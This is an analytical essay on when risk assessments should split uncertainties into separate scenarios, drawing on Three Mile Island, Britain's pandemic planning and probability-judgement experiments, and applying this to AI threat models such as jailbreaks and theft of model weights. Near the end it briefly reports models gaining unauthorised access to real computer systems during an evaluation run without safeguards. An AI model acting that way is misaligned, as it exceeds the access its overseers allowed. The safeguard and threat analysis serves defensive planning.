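After the accident the NRC made plant owners rewrite their emergency procedures. Until then most procedures had been event-based. The crew first identified the accident and then followed the instructions for it. This could not help a crew that didn't know it had a leak. (The procedure for a stuck relief valve had its own fault, since it failed to explain that the reactor would go on losing water until somebody closed the backup valve.)

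Engineers replaced or supplemented these with symptom-based procedures, in which the crew checks a few conditions that matter in almost any accident. The crew checks whether the nuclear reaction has stopped, whether the cooling water is safely below its boiling point, and whether something is carrying the heat away. If any of these conditions isn't met, the crew acts to restore it, whatever caused the problem. A typical rule is to leave the emergency pumps running until the water is well below boiling at its current pressure. A crew that followed this rule at Three Mile Island would have saved the core even while believing that the valve was shut.

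In the previous section's terms, this is one plan that works acceptably in several branches when nobody can tell them apart in time. It is probably the strongest evidence in the nuclear case against simply adding more scenarios, because a longer list of accidents, each with its own procedure, would have given the operators more to search through while the alarms were sounding.

But somebody had to analyse the accidents separately to learn that the rules worked in all of them, and the rules don't always work equally well. If a tube bursts inside a steam generator, the emergency pumps keep pushing radioactive water out through the break, so the crew has to reduce the flow once it safely can. Many plants have therefore kept specific procedures for accidents like this one and use the symptom-based checks alongside them.

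### Britain's two epidemics

Hallett (2024), who chairs Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19, concluded in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad had thought it was among the best prepared countries in the world.

British officials assessed national emergencies by writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each group of risks. This was a challenging but plausible example, which they did not mean as a prediction. For infectious disease in humans they consistently wrote two. One was an influenza pandemic, and the other was an "emerging infectious disease" other than influenza. Hallett compares the figures in three successive assessments:

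| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

So Britain did have a separate entry for a new disease other than influenza. In 2019 officials expected such a disease to kill about one four-thousandth as many people as an influenza pandemic.

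The two scenarios also rested on different assumptions about what a government could do. The influenza figures did not include any effect of the official response. Planners assumed that half the population would become ill, and prepared to deal with the consequences. For the emerging disease, officials assumed that basic contact tracing (finding and warning people a patient may have infected) would bring the outbreak under control. A small team of specialists could do the tracing for an outbreak of that size.

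Covid-19 was as large as the first scenario but needed measures that appeared only in the second. Nobody had considered a new disease that would spread like a pandemic and require nationwide contact tracing. When the virus arrived, Britain had no system of testing, tracing and isolation that it could expand to that scale. Planners had also given little thought to quarantine, border controls or the damage these might do to the economy and to vulnerable people. The government had one pandemic strategy, written in 2011 for influenza, and Hallett found that it virtually abandoned the strategy when it first faced the virus.

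Even for the minor entry, preparation was weaker than the national assessments suggested. From 2008 to 2019 they repeatedly stated that the health department had a contingency plan for SARS, the coronavirus disease that broke out in 2002 and 2003. The Inquiry asked for this plan but received only interim plans that two public health agencies had written for SARS and a related disease, MERS. It was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. A separate entry in a risk register is of little use unless it leads people to buy, build or rehearse something.

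### Was this really a failure to split?

The figures support Hallett's first criticism, that the government relied too much on a single scenario, but they also support a slightly different reading. Officials had separated influenza from other diseases, then based their estimate for the other diseases on one outbreak, SARS, and treated it almost as a fixed number. Their expert committee on dangerous pathogens had advised in 2013 that a new respiratory disease was likely, but that nobody could yet estimate its probability or impact any further. If officials had taken that advice literally and kept one entry for emerging diseases, with a very wide range of severity from 200 deaths to several hundred thousand, the upper end would have looked quite like Covid-19.

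A wide range might still not have been enough. Contact tracing by a specialist team works for 2,000 cases but breaks down somewhere before two million, and a country then needs laboratories, call centres and money for people who have to stay at home. The response has to change at that point, as it does when floodwater reaches a pump. Planners could have split the emerging disease by size, but they would first have had to ask at what size their response stopped working.

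Other witnesses thought the main problem was the belief that a pandemic could not be stopped. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, called this a failure of "doctrine". Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, "half" agreed. He thought planners had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that it was also sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails. The epidemiologist John Edmunds attributed the doctrine to the influenza scenario itself, because officials had included almost no mitigation in it.

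If Hancock is right, adding a scenario might have changed little. Officials could have added a coronavirus pandemic, assumed that half the population would catch that too, and ordered more of the same supplies. If they had instead asked how to slow the spread of influenza, they might have built some of the testing and tracing capacity that Britain lacked in 2020, even without another scenario.

In the 2019 assessment, officials explained that they had left countermeasures out of the pandemic figures because their effect would "depend on the nature of the virus". That is a good reason not to put one number on the effect, and by the criterion in the previous section, it is also a reason to analyse more than one kind of virus.

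### More scenarios, and an official who disagreed

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* sets out its recommendation that the British government and the devolved administrations stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios that represent the different risks. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu in 2010, had already worried that people would mistake the worst case for a prediction. The Royal Academy of Engineering told the government in 2021 to develop a range of scenarios for each risk, and several senior scientists, including Whitty and the former chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance, supported this in evidence.

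Katharine Hammond, who ran the British government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that it was unreasonable to plan for everything that could happen, and that her staff did not realistically have the capacity to work through several pandemics. She said Britain used its risk assessments to identify the capabilities it would need, then relied on adapting them quickly.

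This is a serious argument, and it resembles the case for symptom-based procedures, since a general capability can be useful in an emergency that nobody foresaw. But the officials derived their list of capabilities from the two scenarios, and neither required a national contact-tracing system. The influenza scenario assumed that the disease would spread regardless, and the other needed only a small team. Reactor engineers could write good general rules because they had tested them against different kinds of accidents. Hammond's approach would have needed at least a few more scenarios for the same purpose, though perhaps far less than a full plan for each.

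The Inquiry also agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering that planners should give less weight to likelihood, since they can rarely estimate it with confidence. Planners who ignored likelihood altogether would have no grounds for leaving any disaster out, which would conflict with the reasoning about break-even probabilities in the previous section. But the advice is a sound warning against false precision. The planners used a figure of 200 deaths even though the expert committee had declined to give one.

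Arguments about likelihood can also use up time in an emergency. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports evidence from Mark Sedwill, Britain's most senior civil servant in early 2020, who thought the government had been slow to act partly because it focused on how likely the reasonable worst case was.

The government had begun to change its methods before Hallett reported. Its 2022 assessment contained more general scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases, which she welcomed but described as apparently still a work in progress. She also said ministers had not yet explained clearly how they would carry out the engineers' advice. In its reply to her report, the UK Government accepted a duty to learn the Inquiry's lessons and wrote that the risks facing the country had grown in frequency and scale. In its later reply to the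 Inquiry's second report, it said that it had made significant changes to its crisis structures because of the first, and that it had published a Resilience Action Plan in July 2025. The old entry for emerging diseases is a reason to check whether having more scenarios has changed what planners buy or build, and neither reply shows whether it has.

### Two cases chosen because they failed

We know so much about these cases because they went badly. The President's Commission took more than 150 lengthy depositions and interviews, and the Inquiry collected over 200 witness statements for its first report alone. Nobody investigates this thoroughly when a regulator treats two accidents as one and nothing goes wrong. The two cases therefore show that folding dangers together can lead to a wrong decision, but not how often it does. They also help explain how it happens. The people in charge chose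 a base case that was the worst by one measure, such as the size of a break or the number of deaths, and then overlooked a danger that required a different response.

The first failure also included a success. Engineers had designed Three Mile Island around the large break, and the reactor and its buildings held nearly all of the radioactive iodine. About 7.5 million curies remained in the cooling system, and no more than 17 escaped. Planning around the large break had left the operators unprepared, but it also gave the public strong protection against an accident that the designers had hardly studied. Analysts who look only for the harm done by folding dangers together will tend to miss such benefits.

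Hindsight also makes the missing scenario look more obvious than it was. Some witnesses described Covid-19 to the Inquiry as a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejected this because SARS and MERS had both shown what a coronavirus could do, and she seems right that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable as a general possibility. But she also accepted that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk. An official in 2016 with time to develop one more scenario would have had many candidates, and would not have known that a coronavirus pandemic was four years away.

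Touzet and colleagues examined how five established industries, including nuclear power and aviation, model their risks. They found that each combines firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events with probability estimates for a broader range of events. They recommend the same mixture for advanced AI, and attribute part of the safety improvement in such industries to risk modelling. Their sample has the opposite bias, toward fields that already had mature methods. The study also leaves open how the guarantees and the estimates should influence each other. In 1979, American nuclear regulation had both a guarantee against the large break and an estimate that small leaks were more likely, but the estimate had not yet changed what the regulator required plants to do.

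## What does splitting cost?

The way an analyst divides up a list of risks changes the probabilities that people give for the items on it. Splitting can also make one large risk look like several small ones, and every extra scenario takes up the time of experts, who are already scarce. These are reasons not to split whenever there is doubt, even though officials in the cases of Three Mile Island and Britain's pandemic plans had neglected dangers that needed a different response.

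### What people leave out of "other"

Engineers often sort everything that could go wrong with a machine into a branching diagram called a fault tree. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), tested how much the choice of branches affects people's estimates. They showed experienced mechanics a tree of reasons a car might not start, with seven main branches that included a weak battery, a faulty ignition system, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

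Another group of mechanics saw the tree with three branches missing. The missing causes were still as common, so the cars they accounted for now belonged under "all other problems". If the first group had put 40 cars in those three branches, the second group should have put about 40 more under "all other problems" than the first group did. The second group put too few cars there. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people thought a branch was more important when it was divided into two.

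*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, but they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

This is a problem for Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row, which is supposed to cover everything nobody has listed. A developer with a handful of AI threat models and one row for the rest will probably put too little probability in that row. So the experiment supports splitting as a way to remind people what they have forgotten, but the reminder itself will affect their estimates.

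### Naming a possibility makes it seem likelier

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge the probability of a description and not of the event it describes. Each description has some amount of "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A is then

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

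The theory's main assumption is that "unpacking" a description into specific possibilities usually increases its support. Suppose an expert estimates the probability that the next serious misuse of AI will be a cyberattack. If the support is 3 for a cyberattack and 7 for anything else (invented numbers), the answer is 30%. If the question instead lists "ransomware, data theft, sabotage of a power grid or any other cyberattack", the support might rise to 5 and the answer to about 42%. Listing the alternatives to a cyberattack in more detail would lower the answer again.

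Tversky and Koehler confirmed this pattern in experiments. They also tested whether it occurs because people take the mention of a possibility as a hint that it is likely. Each participant estimated the percentage of couples who have a certain number of children, and that number was the last digit of the participant's own telephone number. Nobody could take a random digit as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

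Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same effect in doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others read the same description but had a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Those with the long list gave a total of 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities. Gastroenteritis got 31% from the doctors with the short list and 16% from those with the long one.

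In another test, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had suffered a heart attack. Each judged only one of four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, but the averages add up to 164%. Every group also overestimated its outcome compared with published survival figures. The totals start to exceed 100% when there are three possibilities instead of two. When the researchers asked medical students about only surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

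A longer list can also change what people recommend. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with fever and a headache to 148 medical students and reminded them that many diagnoses were possible. When the reminder named only sinusitis, 20% of the students would have ordered a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% would have. It isn't clear which group was closer to the right answer, since the longer list may have reminded some students of a condition worth checking for. Either way, an AI risk analyst who adds named scenarios to a report should expect readers to want more safeguards, even without new evidence.

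*Medicine in words and numbers* (2007) found the unpacking effect again in three medical cases, whether people answered in words, numbers or both.

### The pull towards equal shares

The number of categories also affects the probabilities people assign. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) suggests that people dividing probability among several events start by giving each an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. Suppose an analyst asks experts about three outcomes: catastrophe through misuse, catastrophe through accident, and no catastrophe. Misuse starts with a third of the probability. If the analyst splits misuse by whether states, criminals or lone individuals are responsible, the three kinds of misuse together start with three fifths.

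Fox and Clemen found this bias in five studies, with both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it. They concluded that the usual explanations of the fault-tree result, such as forgetting the missing branches or misunderstanding the categories, could not fully account for the bias.

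*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) tested 603 Americans in a repeat of four experiments from 2003, and only partly replicated the results. In one experiment, participants read part of a letter recommending a job candidate. Some judged how likely it was that the candidate would get the offer, which suggests two possibilities. Others judged how likely it was that the person who got the offer would be this candidate, which suggests one possibility for each of ten applicants. The median answers were 70% and 50%, compared with 40% and 23% in the original experiment. The effect also appeared in two questions about the weather and, less clearly, in one about sport, but not in one about share prices.

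The original researchers also found that the wording changed people's choices. When it suggested two possibilities, 23% of participants took a risky bet, compared with 11% when it suggested many. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, not a reliable difference. The original experiment paid some participants according to their choice, and the replication did not. Ding and Feldman call their replication "mostly successful", while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, lists it as mixed. Both descriptions seem fair, since the effect on probabilities is probably real but smaller than people first thought, and this effect on choices is in doubt.

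There is better evidence that categories affect how people divide money. In *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* (2020), members of a college community divided financial aid among income brackets. The amount they gave to households earning $75,000 or less changed greatly depending on where the researchers had arbitrarily drawn the brackets. A funder who sees AI misuse split into four headings and misalignment under only one could easily spend more on misuse just because it has more headings.

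### Can analysts correct for it?

Giving a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave lower and upper probabilities, and their ranges also changed with the categories. An analyst who folds an uncertainty and gives it a wide range should still check where the range came from.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. By this standard, an analyst should not ask experts to compare "a criminal group uses a model to attack a hospital" with "misalignment". The analyst should either broaden the attack to "misuse" or describe a misalignment scenario in similar detail.

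Analysts can also correct the answers afterwards. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a stated probability as a mixture of the person's belief and an equal share for each category. It proposes a simple correction, with some early evidence that it works. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) present a more elaborate version for online surveys, where answers also depend on people's earlier answers.

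The basic idea fits in one line. If *n* is the number of categories and *w* is the weight a person gives to their own belief, then

stated probability = w · belief + (1 − w) / n

Suppose a group of experts gives an event a 22% probability when it is one of two categories, and a similar group gives it 14.5% when it is one of four. The equal share falls by 25 percentage points, from 50% to 25%, and the answer falls by 7.5, so the weight on the equal share must be 7.5/25, or 0.3. Removing its effect leaves a belief of 10% in both groups. This only works if both groups give the equal share the same weight. It also requires twice as many experts, which is a problem in a field with few of them.

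A simpler precaution is to ask one group about the whole and another about the parts, then check whether the answers for the parts add up to the answer for the whole. If they don't, the analyst at least knows that the list of parts is affecting the answers.

### How splitting can hide a risk

Splitting can make risks look smaller as well as larger. Suppose a developer has promised not to release an AI model if any scenario for a major catastrophe has a probability above 1% a year. Its analysts estimate one scenario's probability at 4% a year. They divide it by attacker and target into eight scenarios that cannot happen together, each with a probability of 0.5%. All eight are below the limit, so the developer can release the model, although the chance of a catastrophe is still 4% a year.

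Splitting a threat model can raise the total risk that a limit allows, even when everyone acts in good faith. An analyst may have good reasons for wanting eight scenarios, and a colleague may apply the limit to each one because the rule is worded that way. Murray and colleagues mention an American aviation rule under which failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If a regulator applied a limit like that separately to 100 kinds of failure, the total could reach almost one failure in ten million flight hours.

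The obvious remedy is to apply the limit to the total. For each level of damage, Kaplan and Garrick's curve adds up the probabilities of all scenarios with at least that much damage, so dividing a scenario by attacker or target doesn't change the curve. But the rule also has to define which harms belong in the total, because a regulator could put any developer over the limit by adding together enough unrelated risks.

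Whether splitting hides a risk or exaggerates it depends largely on where the numbers come from. In the example, the analysts started with a total of 4% and divided it. If they had asked experts about each of the eight scenarios separately, the total might have been far too high. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) offers one explanation. People judge a probability by recalling a few cases, and because the sample is small, they move their answer towards 50%. In this model, each additional part adds a fixed amount to the total. Suppose people recall 18 cases and adjust each answer as though they had seen two more, one where the event happens and one where it doesn't. A true 4% then becomes 8.6% when they judge it whole, while eight parts of 0.5% become about 5.5% each, or 44% in all. Real experts would probably do better because they know such events are rare, but even one extra percentage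 point on each scenario would triple the total to 12%.

Risk matrices have a similar weakness. A risk matrix is a table that gives a rating, such as "medium" or "high", to each combination of likelihood band and severity band. After the split, each of the eight scenarios might fall into a lower likelihood band and get a lower rating, and a matrix has no rule for adding up eight medium risks.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that little research had tested whether risk matrices improve decisions, and showed that they can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a matrix treats any chance below 10% as low and any loss from $10 million to $100 million as moderate. A 9% chance of losing $90 million then gets a lower rating than an 11% chance of losing $11 million, though the expected loss is almost seven times as large. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal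 Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which an American military standard ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that matrices can correctly compare only a small fraction of pairs of hazards, but finds them useful for keeping workshops on track and showing managers what to look at first. That seems reasonable if nobody uses the ratings to decide whether a total is acceptable.

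### 560 kinds of cyberattack

The most immediate drawback of splitting is the extra work for people who have to put numbers on AI risk. Murray and colleagues define a cyberattack scenario by its attacker, target and method. Their scale for attackers has five levels, from amateur hackers to the most capable states. They take targets from official lists of critical sectors, such as finance and healthcare, and start their list of methods from a study of real incidents involving AI. Together these give 560 combinations.

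Each scenario that Murray and colleagues keep needs many estimates. For every quantity in a scenario, experts consider about five levels of AI capability. At each level they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. A scenario with twelve probabilities, the number one reviewer had to deal with, therefore takes 240 numbers from each expert. The experts then discuss their answers and may revise them. At that rate, all 560 combinations would take more than 134,000 numbers per expert before any revision. Murray and colleagues are already testing whether language models can replace some of the experts.

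They first narrow the list by history and plausibility, preferring attacks that have been common and dropping unrealistic pairings, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded military target. Then they look for scenarios in which AI makes the most difference, because it gives attackers an important new skill, lets them attack much more often, or makes something possible for the first time. Cybersecurity experts check the choices. The resulting nine cyber risk models are fewer than 2% of the combinations.

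These are sensible rules for finding the scenarios that contribute most to the total, but none of them is based on whether a combination needs a different safeguard. An analyst could drop a rare kind of attack that is also the only one against which the developer's filters don't work. The preference for common attacks has the same drawback as preparing for influenza because most recent pandemics have been influenza. Murray and colleagues add some novel scenarios to make the selection more varied, which helps, but it would help more to choose some specifically because the usual safeguards would fail against them.

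### How finely to divide a single scenario

After choosing a scenario, the analyst has to decide how many steps to divide it into. Unlike separate scenarios, the steps must all succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Murray and colleagues see several advantages in finer steps. Experts find a narrow question easier to answer, and researchers can match it to a particular test of an AI model's abilities. Finer steps also make it easier to see where an attack is most difficult and where a safeguard would help most.

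An expert estimating whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on all their knowledge of break-ins, including methods that nobody has written down. If the analyst instead asks about each method on a list, the list will miss some. Experts may also picture different attacks when they answer these narrower questions, so that the combined answer doesn't describe any attack that could really happen.

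Murray and colleagues keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step and the steps cover every way AI could help. They also stop when choosing the parts would introduce more error than a single overall estimate. This usually happens when there are data on how often a step succeeds but not on how attackers manage it.

The rule for when to stop splitting can conflict with the aim of covering every way that AI helps. Records of past break-ins are useful for estimating how often attackers succeed without AI, but much less so for estimating how often they would succeed with it, because AI may help with only one part of the job. Murray and colleagues partly address this by first estimating the risk without AI and then the increase from AI, but someone still has to consider the parts of the job to make the second estimate.

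They also leave out steps that an attack doesn't need. If an analyst adds three unnecessary steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the calculated risk falls by almost half. Detail can also hide a risk in this way, and it is harder to notice than the eight scenarios at 0.5% because each added step looks like extra care.

Another of their rules is to avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path. This keeps the arithmetic manageable, but the best safeguard is most likely to change where the path forks. For example, it changes when a criminal who can't get past the filters steals the weights instead. The analysis will leave out the fork unless the analyst sets up separate scenarios for it at the start.

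### A longer list with rougher numbers

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, have the opposite worry, that most assessments of AI cover a selection of commonly cited hazards and rarely explain why they left out the rest. In their method, assessors go systematically through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of different fields, what it can act on, and the parts of society it could affect. They look for hazards under each heading, then trace how each hazard could lead to harm.

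Wisakanto and colleagues' method can produce far more scenarios than that of Murray and colleagues, who call the result "systematic, but potentially overwhelming". To keep the work manageable, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, often covering a factor of ten. Assessors also write down their evidence and assumptions.

The fault-tree experiment gives some support to this approach, since people who see only the well-known hazards will probably underestimate the others. But broad bands make the effects of splitting harder to see. If a band covers a factor of ten, an assessor who divides a scenario into ten equal parts moves each part down a whole band. Wisakanto and colleagues combine all the assessed risks in a final report card, which can recombine the parts if the assessors haven't already dismissed each one as too small to matter. The report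 card can't correct the estimates themselves, though, and if assessors slightly overestimate each of several hundred scenarios, the total could be much too high.

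## Which tests should an uncertainty pass before it gets its own threat model?

The procedure below turns the two conditions for a useful split, a change of ranking and a high enough probability, into steps. It combines the decision analysis, the reactor engineers' grouping rules and the experiments on probability judgement described so far. No AI company or regulator has adopted it, and nobody has tested it on a real assessment.

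### The procedure

The analyst first lists the interventions somebody could actually choose, including a research programme or a delay. The main test is to suppose that the branch is certainly true and ask which intervention would then be best. If it differs from the best intervention in the base case, the ranking changes.

Often nobody can estimate the effects well enough to rank anything. Three signs suggest that the ranking probably changes, and an analyst can check them without numbers:

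- A safeguard that the base case relies on fails outright. A filter that catches half as many attacks may still be worth improving, but one that the attacker never meets is not.
- Somebody would need different evidence to notice the danger, as the operators at Three Mile Island did.
- The response has to come earlier, because the harm is faster or because nobody can undo it.

These signs are not conclusive. Suppose filters remove 60% of the loss in the base case and 30% in the branch, while taking dangerous material out of the training data removes 40% in both. The better choice changes from filters to removing the material, even though the filters haven't failed and the evidence and timing are the same. A safeguard can also fail without changing which option is best, if it was never the best one.

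The last step is a floor on probability, which is the break-even value. If preparing for the base case when the branch is true costs *r* times as much as the opposite mistake, then

break-even probability = 1 / (1 + r)

If *r* is between 10 and 100, the break-even probability is between about 1% and 9%. If every expert puts the probability of the branch above 9%, the analyst doesn't need a more precise estimate of *r*.

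The probability floor is much less useful for the most extreme harms. If one mistake is a million times worse than the other, even a branch with a one-in-a-million probability passes, and nobody can reliably distinguish that probability from one in a billion. Almost every branch then qualifies, and staff time becomes the limit. It makes more sense to prioritize the branches by how much harm a different intervention would prevent for its cost.

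| What the analyst finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The ranking changes, and the branch could plausibly reach the break-even probability | Split: give the branch its own steps, evidence, safeguards and rating |
| The ranking changes, but the branch is clearly too unlikely | List it as a pathway, and note what evidence would make it likelier |
| A sign is present, but the same intervention is best | List it as a pathway, so that somebody provides the extra safeguard or monitoring |
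| A sign is present, nobody can rank the interventions, and the branch isn't clearly too unlikely | Split until somebody can rank them |
| The ranking stays the same, and no sign is present | Fold: change the frequency or the damage, using a wide range if necessary |

### More attackers of the same kind

If there turn out to be 100 equally skilled criminal groups instead of 50, as in the earlier example, the ranking stays the same and there is no sign that a separate threat model is needed. The analyst therefore keeps the existing threat model and changes only the severity.

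The number of groups that might attempt an attack can greatly affect the size of the risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Anthropic's August 2026 estimates for new kinds of biological weapon and asks how many groups there are. Anthropic puts the chance that a particular group attempts to make such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one group. Mowshowitz reports overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which are ten times as high and so consistent with ten groups. With thirty groups, the upper estimate would be about 6%, which would give the developer three times as much reason to act but no new reason to prefer one safeguard to another.

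This changes when a safeguard has a fixed capacity. Automatic filters can examine every exchange, so if attempts double, they block twice as many. Safeguards that depend on people can't keep up as easily. Anthropic manually vets customers who want an exemption from its filters, and its staff have to fix each new jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards). In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that fixing the jailbreaks found by outside testers had taken longer than it had hoped.

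Suppose a team can fix ten jailbreaks a month, and *n* new ones arrive each month at random. By a standard queueing formula, the average time until a fix is 1/(10 − *n*) months. That is about six days with five new jailbreaks a month and a full month with nine. With ten or more, the backlog keeps growing. Anthropic expects a person without expertise to need help over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so a jailbreak that works for a month is far more useful to them than one that works for six days.

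If the developer can hire more people, the analyst can still fold the uncertainty into the existing threat model and recommend a bigger budget. If it can't hire fast enough for the team to cope, the best response may be something else, such as suspending all exemptions or checking every customer's identity, and the overload then needs a separate analysis. Anthropic includes the number of potential attackers among the changes it watches for, which is sensible because the number may matter only once it gets large.

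### Theft of model weights

Theft shows all three signs. A thief avoids the developer's filters, customer vetting, bans and jailbreak fixes. The stolen model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but Anthropic says that publicly known jailbreaks get around such refusals in most of today's models when there are no filters as backup. Someone who needs months of help can also keep using the model, because nobody can cut off their access.

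The developer's conversation records don't cover a stolen copy of its model running elsewhere. The developer is more likely to detect the theft itself, for instance by noticing terabytes of data leaving its network, and Anthropic limits outgoing traffic partly for this reason. The developer has to act before the theft because it can't get the copy back.

In this branch, then, securing the weights matters more than improving the filters. In February Anthropic thought that most attackers would find theft very challenging, but that doesn't settle whether theft is likely enough to pass the floor. Its protections do not aim to stop state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten other groups with comparable resources, or insiders with persistent access to the weights. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still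 excludes states and sophisticated insiders, and says no leading developer can yet stop them. It also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow. Stricter customer checks and similar measures make it harder to get an unfiltered model in other ways, which makes theft more attractive.

This complicates the floor, because the developer's choice affects the probability. In the earlier example, filters were the better choice when the probability of theft was 10%. If better filters pushed some criminals towards theft and raised that probability to 12%, removing dangerous material from the training data would become the slightly better choice.

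Theft of a model's weights needs a separate analysis by these tests, but Anthropic's February report includes it as two of the eight variants in its threat model for known chemical and biological weapons. In one variant, attackers steal the weights for their own use. In the other, a thief releases an unprotected copy and someone else uses it to make a weapon.

Anthropic has still considered the safeguard. The February report describes ten security controls, including a rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights.

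Separate threat models can hide the total benefit of security, since a stolen model could contribute to several kinds of harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a security project costs 30 and prevents losses of 12 from known weapons, 15 from new ones and 20 from automated research by malicious actors. An analyst who weighs the full cost against one threat model at a time will reject the project each time, although it prevents losses of 47 in total.

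Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly avoids this. Its July version recommends protection against theft in three of its four risk categories, with stricter standards for more capable models. For known weapons, developers should guard against opportunistic thieves. For new weapons, they need roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Once AI can automate research, developers should ensure that not even a team backed by a leading state could become much more dangerous by stealing the weights. A developer can compare the categories and build to the highest standard that applies.

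The single rating of "very low but not negligible" for all eight variants is harder to defend, because readers can't tell from it how much of the risk comes from a thief whom the security controls don't aim to stop. The threat model for known weapons is about individuals and small groups, but when a thief releases a copy, the thief and the user may be different people. For example, a state could steal the weights, and a small group could use the copy after it leaked. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, partly because the thief would have to spread the model without the company noticing and shutting it down. That may be optimistic once copies are on many machines.

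Theft is probably best analyzed once, with the results used in every threat model where stolen weights matter. Theft is a step towards several harms, so analysts might count the same deaths twice if they made it a fifth threat model.

A model can also run without its safeguards when nobody has stolen it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, which affected roughly 50,000 people. Testers also sometimes remove safeguards on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes models that gained unauthorised access to real computer systems while running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation. In both cases, unlike after a theft, the developer still controls the model. Anthropic could turn its biological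 filters back on and search the stored conversations for misuse. A pathway with a regular check that the filters are running seems enough for that kind of failure.

### What if nobody has a good intervention yet?

The main test depends on which interventions exist today. Suppose nothing a developer can do now would stop a determined state from stealing model weights. No existing safeguard would then be much better than another against that threat, so an analyst who applies the test mechanically might fold the most dangerous possibility into another threat model.

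This is why the list has to include research and delay. In the earlier example, theft caused a loss of 300, and better filters removed 15 of it. Consider a research project that costs the same as the filters and has a 20% chance of producing security good enough to remove 200. It removes 40 on average, so the ranking changes even though the security doesn't exist yet. (The project also has to finish before the theft, which is a good argument for starting early.)

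Analysts will still have to repeat the comparison as new options appear. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap that it had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security practices. If such practices become practical, some branches that once required the same response will require different ones. Analysts who recorded why they merged each branch can then reconsider only the branches that the new option affects.

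### Writing a scenario to discover something, or to persuade

A scenario can be useful even if it doesn't change any ranking. Bryant and Lempert (2010), quoted in the lecture *Scenario discovery* (2025), say that scenarios capture decision-makers' imaginations, reduce overconfidence, and make inconvenient futures easier to consider. For example, an official who would never read a table of losses might well read a two-page story about a theft.

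The better reason to write a separate threat model may be to discover dangers that the existing ones miss. Trutnevyte, Guivarch and colleagues (2016), in *Reinvigorating the Scenario Technique to Expand Uncertainty Consideration*, argue that most climate and energy studies with a handful of scenarios capture only a subset of the uncertainties about the future. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about Anthropic's eight sabotage pathways. Safeguards that work against eight listed dangers are reassuring about an unlisted one only if nobody designed them with those eight in mind. Machine-learning researchers test models on data kept out of training for the same reason.

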